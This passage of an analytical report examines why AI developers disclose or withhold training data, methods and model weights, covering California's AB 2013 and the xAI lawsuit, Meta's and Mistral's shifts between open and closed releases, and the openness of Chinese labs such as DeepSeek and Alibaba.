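The leading American labs have almost the same grades, although they differ in their stated values and in how much other information they voluntarily disclose. This weakens the transparency index researchers' conclusion that openness depends mainly on company choice, at least for training data. The small developers with the highest grades show that a good summary is possible. But they have less to fear from competitors, and those that trained on openly licensed text also have less to fear from publishers, so their grades fit both explanations.

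DeepSeek got low grades even though it gives away its weights. If a company wants others to use its model but still won't describe the data, its reasons for withholding that information must differ at least partly from the reasons for keeping weights closed.

The rule might also have helped show whether competition or the risk of lawsuits keeps companies from naming their sources. When all companies must disclose, each loses less to its rivals by naming its sources, but is no less likely to be sued. Their continued silence about disputed sources is therefore some evidence that lawsuits are the reason. The evidence would be stronger if the law had required the same detail from everyone, because a company that gives more than the minimum still helps rivals that don't.

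California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under 12 headings, including its sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether it contains copyrighted material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documents by that date, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, even though the law sets no specific penalty.

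The labs could comply without revealing much, because the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific dataset. On copyright, OpenAI said only that its datasets included "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* considers such disclosures too vague to be useful to creators.

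Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, went to court instead. In its *xAI v. Bonta* complaint, quoted by Simpson, the company said that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public" and that the law would give competitors insight into its methods. It also argued that California was unlawfully compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

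xAI appealed. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), one of the groups supporting California, argued that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business. That is a fair point against the claim that the law destroys trade secrets. It doesn't show that a stricter law would be harmless, though, since a vague summary gives competitors almost nothing to copy.

Companies have been more willing to accept rules about safety. OpenAI's policy agenda supports California's SB 53, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois, which emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Musk's company made a similar distinction when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as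 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

If the labs mainly feared misuse or embarrassment, they would have more reason to resist disclosing their models' dangers than the number of data points in their training data. Instead, they have resisted disclosing details of their data more, as we would expect from companies worried about competitors and copyright suits. But supporting SB 53 also helps OpenAI's reputation, and the company wants a federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks.

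The lawsuit over AB 2013 could also affect these safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure requirement. A ruling that the law took xAI's trade secrets would be narrower. Lawyers on California's side think xAI will probably lose.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

When a company gives several reasons for secrecy, the less flattering ones usually deserve more weight. Sutskever, discussing GPT-4, and Anthropic, answering the transparency index's researchers, both put competition first among their reasons, and a company would not invent that reason to look good.

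Statements in court are harder to interpret. xAI had to argue that its data was a trade secret in order to claim that California was taking its property. Whatever its real motives were, xAI would stress competition in its complaint and leave out any wish to avoid being sued by authors.

The same problem affects public statements about data generally. A company that admits it hides its sources for fear of copyright suits invites suspicion of wrongdoing, so labs will tend to understate this motive. We therefore shouldn't conclude much from how rarely they mention it. Private remarks like those Biderman relayed may be more honest, but outsiders can't check them.

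Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive both to gain an advantage in the AI race and to avoid liability. This seems right for training data. Sutskever's remark that data is technology supports the competitive motive, and his silence when Vincent asked about pirated material is at least consistent with the legal one. No public evidence shows how much either motive contributed. For architecture and computing power, the legal motive is very weak, and competition is the better explanation.

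### Have governments closed the research?

In 2018 Dafoe thought a state that came to see AI as a strategic asset might take control of AI research and close it off. The United States and China now see AI that way, but governments didn't order the main changes in what American labs publish. OpenAI's leaders decided what to leave out of the GPT-4 report and Google's managers wrote its rules on publishing papers, both mainly with competitors in mind.

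State rivalry has affected who can use the technology more than what labs publish. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and for a time they made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. These measures don't stop an American lab from publishing a training method, which anyone in China could then read.

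If the labs mainly wanted to keep their methods from China, they might still share them with each other in confidence. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. That information doesn't help a rival such as OpenAI build a better model, so sharing it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would share methods that do. Several of the strongest Chinese labs also publish their weights and methods, so rivalry between the two countries hasn't led both to close their research.

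But it has given companies another argument for secrecy. Anthropic says that distillation undermines export controls, and that people who don't know about the copying wrongly take China's progress as a sign that the controls have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls, which hold back some of its competitors. Its argument may be correct, but the policy it considers good for the country also serves its commercial interest.

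Governments can also protect secrecy without classifying any papers, by not requiring companies to disclose information. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* quotes a British government report that found no legal requirement for developers to publish information about the copyright works they use. In the United States, Davis+Gilbert warned that a White House executive order had raised the possibility of a federal challenge to AB 2013. Such a challenge could leave Americans knowing less about training data.

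## Why did Meta and Mistral release model weights, and did they continue?

From 2023 to 2025, Meta let people download its language models, even though it had the same rivals as OpenAI and Google and authors were suing it over its training data. Mistral, a much smaller company in Paris, did the same with several of its models. Both companies later withheld the weights of some of their best models, then released weights for large models again in October 2026.

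### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. The LLaMA paper, by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, listed seven sources of training text and each one's share of the mix. It also reported that Meta trained the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for about 21 days. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, which gave none of these figures for GPT-4.

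Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied, and it forbade commercial use. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan, and anyone could get a copy. Within weeks a programmer had written llama.cpp, software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and a Stanford group had turned the smallest model into a usable chatbot for less than $600. Meta hadn't planned this, but it learned how much unpaid work outsiders would do on its models.

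In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to everyone, including businesses. It argued that outside developers would find problems and that its own teams would learn from them, according to Fortune (2023). Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The Open Source Initiative objected that a model with restrictions on its use was not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. By then Meta had stopped naming its data sources, but it described in detail how it turned the raw model into a chatbot, using 27,540 written examples and more than a million human judgements of which of two answers was better.

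Meta was most open in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper of about 90 pages, reports that the largest model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation used earlier for GPT-3 gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the paper's figure and is about 120 times GPT-3's total. Meta also reported that the training run had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware, which a rival planning a run of that size would have found very useful to know. But Meta described the training data only in broad categories, such as 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning, and didn't say where the text came from.

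Apart from its description of the data, this paper is as complete as Google's papers on the Transformer and BERT. It is therefore the best evidence against the claim that leading labs stopped describing their flagship models after GPT-4.

Meta did not write a comparable paper for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. It published much shorter documents that gave the models' sizes and roughly how many tokens they were trained on. Meta released only the smaller models and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, as "a teacher for our new models", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Behemoth was still in training, so Meta may have been delaying its release rather than keeping it private.

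| Meta model | Date | Who could download the weights | Main commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, until the leak | No commercial use |
| Llama 2, 3.1 and 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Companies with over 700 million monthly users needed permission |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody | Meta controlled all access |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone | None |
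| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone who accepts the licence | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement before selling access |

### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter with Llama 3.1, titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), partly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also explained how Meta would benefit.

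Entrepreneur quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because Meta's business wasn't selling access to AI. This was mostly true in 2024, when Meta made nearly all its money from advertising. But he had told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share, though he didn't expect that to bring in much money soon.

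Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform. Meta's apps run on iPhones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had stopped Meta from offering some of the features it wanted. If OpenAI or Google owned the best AI, Meta might be in the same position again. This was a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but keeping that model private would have protected it just as well.

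So he needed another reason to give the model away, and it was that other people would improve it. He gave the example of Meta's server designs, which suppliers adopted after Meta published them, saving it billions of dollars. If an outsider found a way to run Llama with 10% less computing power, Meta would save money on every answer it gives its billions of users.

The early work on llama.cpp suggests that releasing weights did bring Meta useful outside work. But outsiders write tools for whichever models are popular, and many of those tools work with several companies' models. Meta could use these even if it released nothing, so the benefit of releasing weights is smaller than the total value of the outside work. Without a release, though, Meta would get less help with problems specific to its own models and have less influence over what the tools did.

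His last commercial argument was that Meta gave up little by releasing a model, because competitors would soon have one as good anyway. The argument was reasonable in 2024, when several companies had models about as good as GPT-4.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported sceptics' simpler explanation, that Meta had come late to AI and was trying to disrupt the field with a powerful free model. OpenAI can't charge businesses as much if they can get a good model for free. This explanation is compatible with everything in the letter, and Meta can afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising.

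But Meta can also push prices down without releasing model weights. When it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 in 2026, it charged a fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme". So a wish to hurt competitors better explains why Meta would sell models at low prices than why it would release their weights.

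The most important of these reasons was that Meta did not sell models. The others made openness attractive, but they would have been much easier to outweigh if Meta had lost paying customers with each release.

### When Meta had something to sell

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. This was a change of emphasis rather than a complete reversal, since he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible.

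Meta had no outstanding model to protect when Zuckerberg published the letter. Critics had panned Llama 4, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using special unreleased versions to raise its test scores. But Meta had just begun spending billions of dollars on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg may have been thinking about the dangers or the commercial value of what the group would build.

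The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Meta gave safety as the reason, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

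Having a model near the frontier wasn't enough to make Meta withhold its weights. Fortune (2024) judged that by July 2024 Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy, yet Meta released that model's weights and a long account of its training. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described Muse Spark as Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights, which on its own would fit the idea that Meta closed its weights as soon as it had a model worth protecting.

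The larger change between 2024 and 2026 was that Meta began selling access to its models, so the main premise of the 2024 letter no longer held. Meta first offered selected users a private preview of Muse Spark through an API, and later opened a paid service, the Meta Model API, with Muse Spark 1.1 as its first model. It now also charges developers a cent for each image they make with Muse Image. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says Meta had begun to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

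This fits the idea that Meta retreated because it had something to protect, but it isn't conclusive. Meta had also replaced many of the people in charge of its models, and Muse Spark was more capable than Llama, so the safety reason could have been genuine too. Meta's next actions are better evidence of its motives.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that is small enough to run on a good home computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled it from the larger Muse and used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Distillation let Meta share some of the larger model's abilities without releasing that model's weights. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Meta also promised to release an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model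 on the market.

Meta's reversal was probably less sudden than Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* suggests. The report points out that Meta hadn't mentioned open source at a launch five days earlier, but Zuckerberg had promised open models in April, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported the plan that month. *Meta Reopens Its Models* also argues that Meta had concluded distribution mattered more than control, after watching Chinese models take a large share of downloads. The loss of downloads is a plausible motive.

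In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). He also asked Washington to remove obstacles for American open models, and Nolan reports that he listed access to training data among American developers' disadvantages. A company that gives its models away has a better case for such help. This gives Meta a political reason for openness that was less prominent in its 2024 list of benefits.

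Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta already had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which the news site Arab48 (2026) reports remain available only through Meta's own services. The site also cites a table from Meta in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, scored 85. Programmers could therefore already get a free model that did better on that test.

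Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others could modify it and run it themselves, and said that the model met its release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). This is consistent with the safety explanation, under which Meta may have waited until the model was safe enough to release. Kimi K3 also supports that explanation, since a criminal gains less from a new open model when a comparable one is already available. But the availability of a comparable model also reduces the commercial cost of the release, so we can't tell from the timing which reason mattered more.

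Meta's licence requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This prevents a large cloud company from using the model to undercut Meta's API, but it does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal with a small income can download the weights for free.

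The old limit of 700 million users affected only a handful of companies, several of which competed with Facebook and Instagram. The new limit affects far more companies, but only if they sell access to the model. Between 2023 and 2026, Meta shifted from protecting its social-media business to protecting a business selling AI.

### Mistral's open and closed models

Zuckerberg's argument explains Mistral less well, because Mistral had no social network and always needed to make money from AI. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 27 September 2023. Less than three months later, on 11 December, it announced both the open-weight model Mixtral and a platform selling developers access to its models, according to the dates on Mistral AI's news page.

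Mistral was never very open about how it trained its models. The papers on Mistral 7B and Mixtral describe the architecture, which anyone with the weights could work out, but include almost nothing about the training data.

In February 2024 Mistral launched a more capable model, Mistral Large, but did not release its weights. It sold access through its own platform and Microsoft's cloud, and claimed that GPT-4 was the only better model available through an API. Mistral had started out promising to bring open models to the frontier, but it kept the first model it considered close to the frontier closed.

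Mistral loosened this policy after five months. On 24 July 2024, a day after Meta released Llama 3.1, it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and non-commercial use. Willison (2024) noted that people could already download a 69-gigabyte compressed version. Mistral must have prepared the release before it saw Llama 3.1, so it wasn't simply reacting to Meta. But closed weights are worth less when a competitor gives away something similar, and Mistral's terms still required businesses to pay.

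Mistral continued to mix the two approaches. In May 2025 it sold Mistral Medium 3 as a closed model, but hinted in the announcement that it would open a larger one (Willison, 2025). That December it released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that it called its most capable to date, under Apache 2.0. Mistral had already gone back to releasing its best model's weights with Large 2, and with Large 3 it again let businesses use them for free.

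Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral released a preview through its API on 6 October and said it would release the model publicly on the 27th, after security experts and government authorities had tested a less restricted version. Mistral published the weights on 29 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, this still met the company's promise to publish them by the end of the month.

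Mistral released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, under a more restrictive licence than Large 3. Businesses may adapt the model and run it for themselves, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Meta had published very similar terms two weeks earlier. Both companies want as many users as possible but don't want cloud providers to collect the money from hosting their models.

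Large 4 doesn't lead the open models either. news.at reports that Mistral claims the highest score among Western open-weight models on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, and that Chinese models score higher. If Mistral had withheld the weights, it would have been asking customers to pay for its model when they could download a better one.

Open weights also help Mistral sell other products and services. A bank or ministry that doesn't want to send its data to an American company can run the model on its own machines and pay Mistral for support, for software or to adapt the model to its documents. In August 2026 Mistral also began offering its customers GLM 5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which suggests that it expects to earn money from running models it didn't make.

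### OpenAI and Nvidia

Strong companies can also release weights without much risk to their main business. OpenAI announced plans for an open model in the spring of 2025, as free models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek were growing in popularity, according to PYMNTS. That August it released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. It described the larger one as performing close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it already sold, and launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later.

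With gpt-oss, OpenAI revealed details that it hid about its flagships. It published the architecture and the number of parameters, let users read the models' raw reasoning, and said that training the larger model had taken 2.1 million chip-hours. It did not release the training data or say exactly how much text it had used. OpenAI disclosed these details about a model that was already behind its best one, much as Meta later did with Muse Spark Open.

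Nvidia has gone further. For Nemotron 3, a family of models it introduced in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, the training software and recipes, and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Nvidia's business depends on selling the chips that others need to train and run models, rather than the models themselves, so it gains when more companies can build their own. Mistral says it used 3,000 Nvidia chips to train Large 3, and the two companies announced a partnership on open models in March 2026.

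### Do these cases refute the prediction?

The releases by Meta and Mistral refute the simple prediction that competition makes every lab more closed. Meta released Llama 3.1 during intense competition, and partly because of it, and published more about the model's training than OpenAI had about any flagship since GPT-3.

These releases are much weaker evidence against the prediction that most frontier labs would stop describing their methods. Among the companies discussed here, only Meta published a long account of how it trained a flagship model close to the best available, and it didn't do so again for Llama 4. Mistral released weights but said little about training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were not flagships, and Nvidia's main product is hardware.

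The cases support the idea that a company's other business affects what it gives away. The best evidence is that Meta became less open with its best models as it started selling access to them. Comparing Meta at two dates is more convincing than comparing it with OpenAI, because the two companies have differed in many other ways.

Google is a problem for this explanation. It also makes most of its money from advertising, and it rents out computing power, so it should have even more to gain than Meta from free models. Yet it keeps Gemini closed and releases weights only for its smaller Gemma models. This is probably because chatbots threaten Google's search business more than they threaten Instagram, and because Google sells Gemini to its cloud customers, but that is an explanation after the fact.

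Meta's stronger models offer a fairer test of the commercial explanation because nobody yet knows what Meta will do with them. If the explanation is right, Meta should release Muse Wonder's weights only once it has something better to sell or a free model has caught up. An earlier release, on terms that let any cloud company resell the model, would be strong evidence against the explanation.

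## Why do Chinese labs publish weights and methods?

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also publishes long accounts of how it trains its models, which Mistral never did and Meta stopped doing after Llama 3.1. It has plenty of competitors and no social network or search engine to fund it, so by the reasoning that explains Meta, it should be one of the more secretive labs.

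### What DeepSeek explains and what it leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts", a model in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It has 61 layers, and in all but the first three, each token goes to one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. DeepSeek also gives the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), the batch sizes, and the learning rate at each stage.

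The usual estimate of training computation for a model like this counts only the parameters in use. It comes to 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly ten times GPT-3's total and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore covers only repeating the final run, which would cost much less than developing V3 did.

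The tricks are the most useful parts for a competitor. A mixture of experts can end up sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for this to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias that affects only how often it receives tokens. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 229-billion-parameter model, the new one raised the score on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3. DeepSeek also reported that it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

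Another technique makes V3 cheaper to run. While a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token in memory. With ordinary attention and V3's dimensions, each layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. V3 instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a short one that encodes word order, which cuts this memory use by about 98%.

This is the kind of valuable but fairly harmless knowledge that labs worried about competitors should hide first. DeepSeek had already used the technique in V2, the model whose low prices set off a price war in China in 2024, but still publicly explained how the technique worked.

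*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did something similar for reasoning models, four months after OpenAI introduced o1 and hid its reasoning. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on selected good answers and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make R1 helpful and harmless. *Nature* published a version of the paper later that year.

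DeepSeek kept publishing after it became famous. It released V4 in April 2026, again with weights, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes detailed tests against a closed competitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 527 comparisons of reports written in Chinese, V4-Pro won 350 and lost 162. On news articles it won by only 27 to 22.

DeepSeek says far less about its data. In the V3 report, it wrote that it used more mathematics and programming than for V2, covered more languages besides English and Chinese, and removed more duplicates. It named no sources and gave no amounts for any kind of text. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3's data in 2020. The omission makes it hard to check Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers.

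In remarks to investors in 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may have explained why the company doesn't publish its data. He said that half of the company, including its most important researchers, was labelling data, and that high-quality labelled data was the main gap between Chinese and American labs. The remarks come from The Low Down's *full transcript of deepseek founder liang wenfengs fundraising meeting*, a translation of a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed. If they are accurate, DeepSeek publishes its methods, which he thinks others would soon find anyway, and withholds the data, which takes the most work to reproduce. Fear of copyright suits would also explain why it withholds the data.

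### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

Other Chinese labs have been less consistent. In April 2025 Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released the weights of eight Qwen3 models, including its flagship, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It said it had trained them on 36 trillion tokens of web pages, documents and computer-generated maths and code (The Decoder, *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors*, 2025). But Alibaba has not released the weights of several other flagships.

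| Alibaba model | Date | Could outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 (preview) | Alibaba promised them "soon" |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | No, though Alibaba promised smaller open models |

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls Qwen3-Max Alibaba's first major model without open weights, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* dates the change to spring 2026. Both probably place the change too late. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Alibaba представила модель Qwen 2.5-Max AI, яка начебто перевершує DeepSeek-V3* reported that Qwen2.5-Max, released within weeks of DeepSeek-V3, was closed at launch. Like Mistral, Alibaba was mixing open and closed models before most people noticed.

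Moonshot AI, a start-up, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with open weights on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which covers the parts of a website that visitors see. No Chinese model had led that leaderboard before. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, opened its GLM-5.3 model in August, after conducting security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

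At the other extreme, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its top models closed. Any explanation of Chinese labs' openness based on conditions across China also has to account for why ByteDance differs.

### What the founders say

Liang gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was well known abroad. He said that by open-sourcing their code and publishing papers, they "don't lose anything" (quoted in University of Technology Sydney (UTS), 2025). He thought any advantage from secrecy would be short-lived, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's real advantage as its team, which would keep accumulating know-how. He also said that people in technology find it rewarding when others follow their work.

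That last point is similar to Bostrom's point about recruitment. But Liang's claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing can't be quite right, because a technique that cuts memory use by 98% helps every competitor in a price war, even if they would have found something similar a year later.

DeepSeek could absorb small losses. At the time, founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The founder's preferences matter a great deal in a lab funded this way, and Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes Liang as a believer in open-source culture.

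That arrangement ended in 2026, when DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had passed $400 million and that it might list its shares in Shanghai the following year. Liang told the new investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The statement doesn't bind him, but he had little reason to make it unless he meant it, since many of the investors would presumably have preferred to hear how he would protect their money.

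DeepSeek earns money by running its models for other people. ChinaTalk cites the company's own analysis from February 2025, which put R1's average daily API income at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of costs. That implies costs of about $87,000 a day. A company that downloads the weights pays DeepSeek nothing, but most companies can't easily run models this large. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

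The main danger of publishing weights is that cloud companies, which have the chips, can sell access to the same model. Meta and Mistral wrote licences to stop this, but DeepSeek's licence allows it for free. Either Liang is confident that DeepSeek can run its own models more cheaply than anyone else, or he doesn't much mind if other companies sell access to them.

### Low prices and few chips

Secrecy is less valuable in China because a month's lead is worth little in such a crowded market. Liang told his investors that "far too many" Chinese companies were building foundation models and that only three or four would end up in real competition. He did not believe that model companies could take most of the profit from AI, because only time and cost separated them.

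Liang said in the 2024 interview that DeepSeek had started the price war by accident and never meant to disrupt the market, according to the translation on MR Online. That may be true, but it is hard to believe that he didn't expect a price war. Low prices can't be the whole explanation for publishing weights and methods, because ByteDance and Alibaba sell in the same market and keep their best models closed.

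The shortage of chips explains more of the difference. American export controls limit the chips Chinese labs can buy, and a lab without enough chips to serve more customers loses very little when those customers run the model themselves. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because its chips couldn't keep up with demand, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). Huawei reportedly allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies.

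If this explanation is right, the labs with the most computing power should be the first to close their models, and that is roughly what has happened. Alibaba sells access to computing power and plans to have 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. But Alibaba and ByteDance are also older and richer than the start-ups, with shareholders and sales departments, so computing power may not be the reason.

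A lab short of chips has another reason to publish its methods, which is to help chipmakers build hardware that suits its training. DeepSeek gave chipmakers advice in its V3 report. For example, it explained that Nvidia's H800 loses precision when adding many low-precision numbers, described its workaround, and asked for better hardware. Nvidia or Huawei can act on that advice only if DeepSeek tells them how it trains. Zuckerberg made the same argument about Meta's server designs.

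### Users abroad and the Chinese government

By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, and Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, according to Jordamøn. More than 290,000 developers had used the models to make 113,000 variations. Alibaba expected to profit from this. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run a small model on their own machines still need a cloud for heavier work.

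Open weights also reach customers who would never send their documents to a server in China. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Either country would be very unlikely to build a national model on a Chinese API, because Beijing could cut off access.

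Free Chinese models also undercut American labs, as sceptics had said Meta's free models did. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (March 2025) that Chinese firms also partly get around the chip restrictions when foreigners improve the Chinese models on other hardware.

The Chinese government approves of open releases. On 17 July 2026, the day after the Kimi K3 release, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". On 16 July, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation that will be based in Shanghai.

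There is much less evidence that the government caused the openness. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen weights since 2023, and Liang had committed DeepSeek to open models by 2024. The state did help at that stage, partly by organising a repository of open models, and The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) argued that sharing helped all Chinese labs catch up. But Liang told his investors that the government "won't give me a single cent" if DeepSeek fails. He was trying to show that he took money seriously and may have been exaggerating, but he didn't sound like someone carrying out a state plan. The government seems mostly to have allowed the openness, which suited it, and praised it after it succeeded.

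### How far behind are the open models?

Whether Chinese labs are still followers depends on how far behind they are. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* put the gap at about seven months in summer 2026, but didn't explain how it was measured. Epoch AI estimated in May that open models were about four months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, but only for cyber tasks, which are a poor guide to how well a model writes or does biology.

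The gap varies widely between tests. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. In November 2024, DeepSeek's R1-Lite solved 52.5% of a set of advanced maths problems, against 44.6% for OpenAI's two-month-old o1-preview. On the frontend leaderboard in July 2026, the gap was briefly below zero.

Comparing Chinese models only with publicly available American ones also makes the gap look smaller than it is. American labs have finished models that few or no customers can use, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead those are. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but they have fewer chips, so they probably hold back less.

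### Signs of closing in 2026

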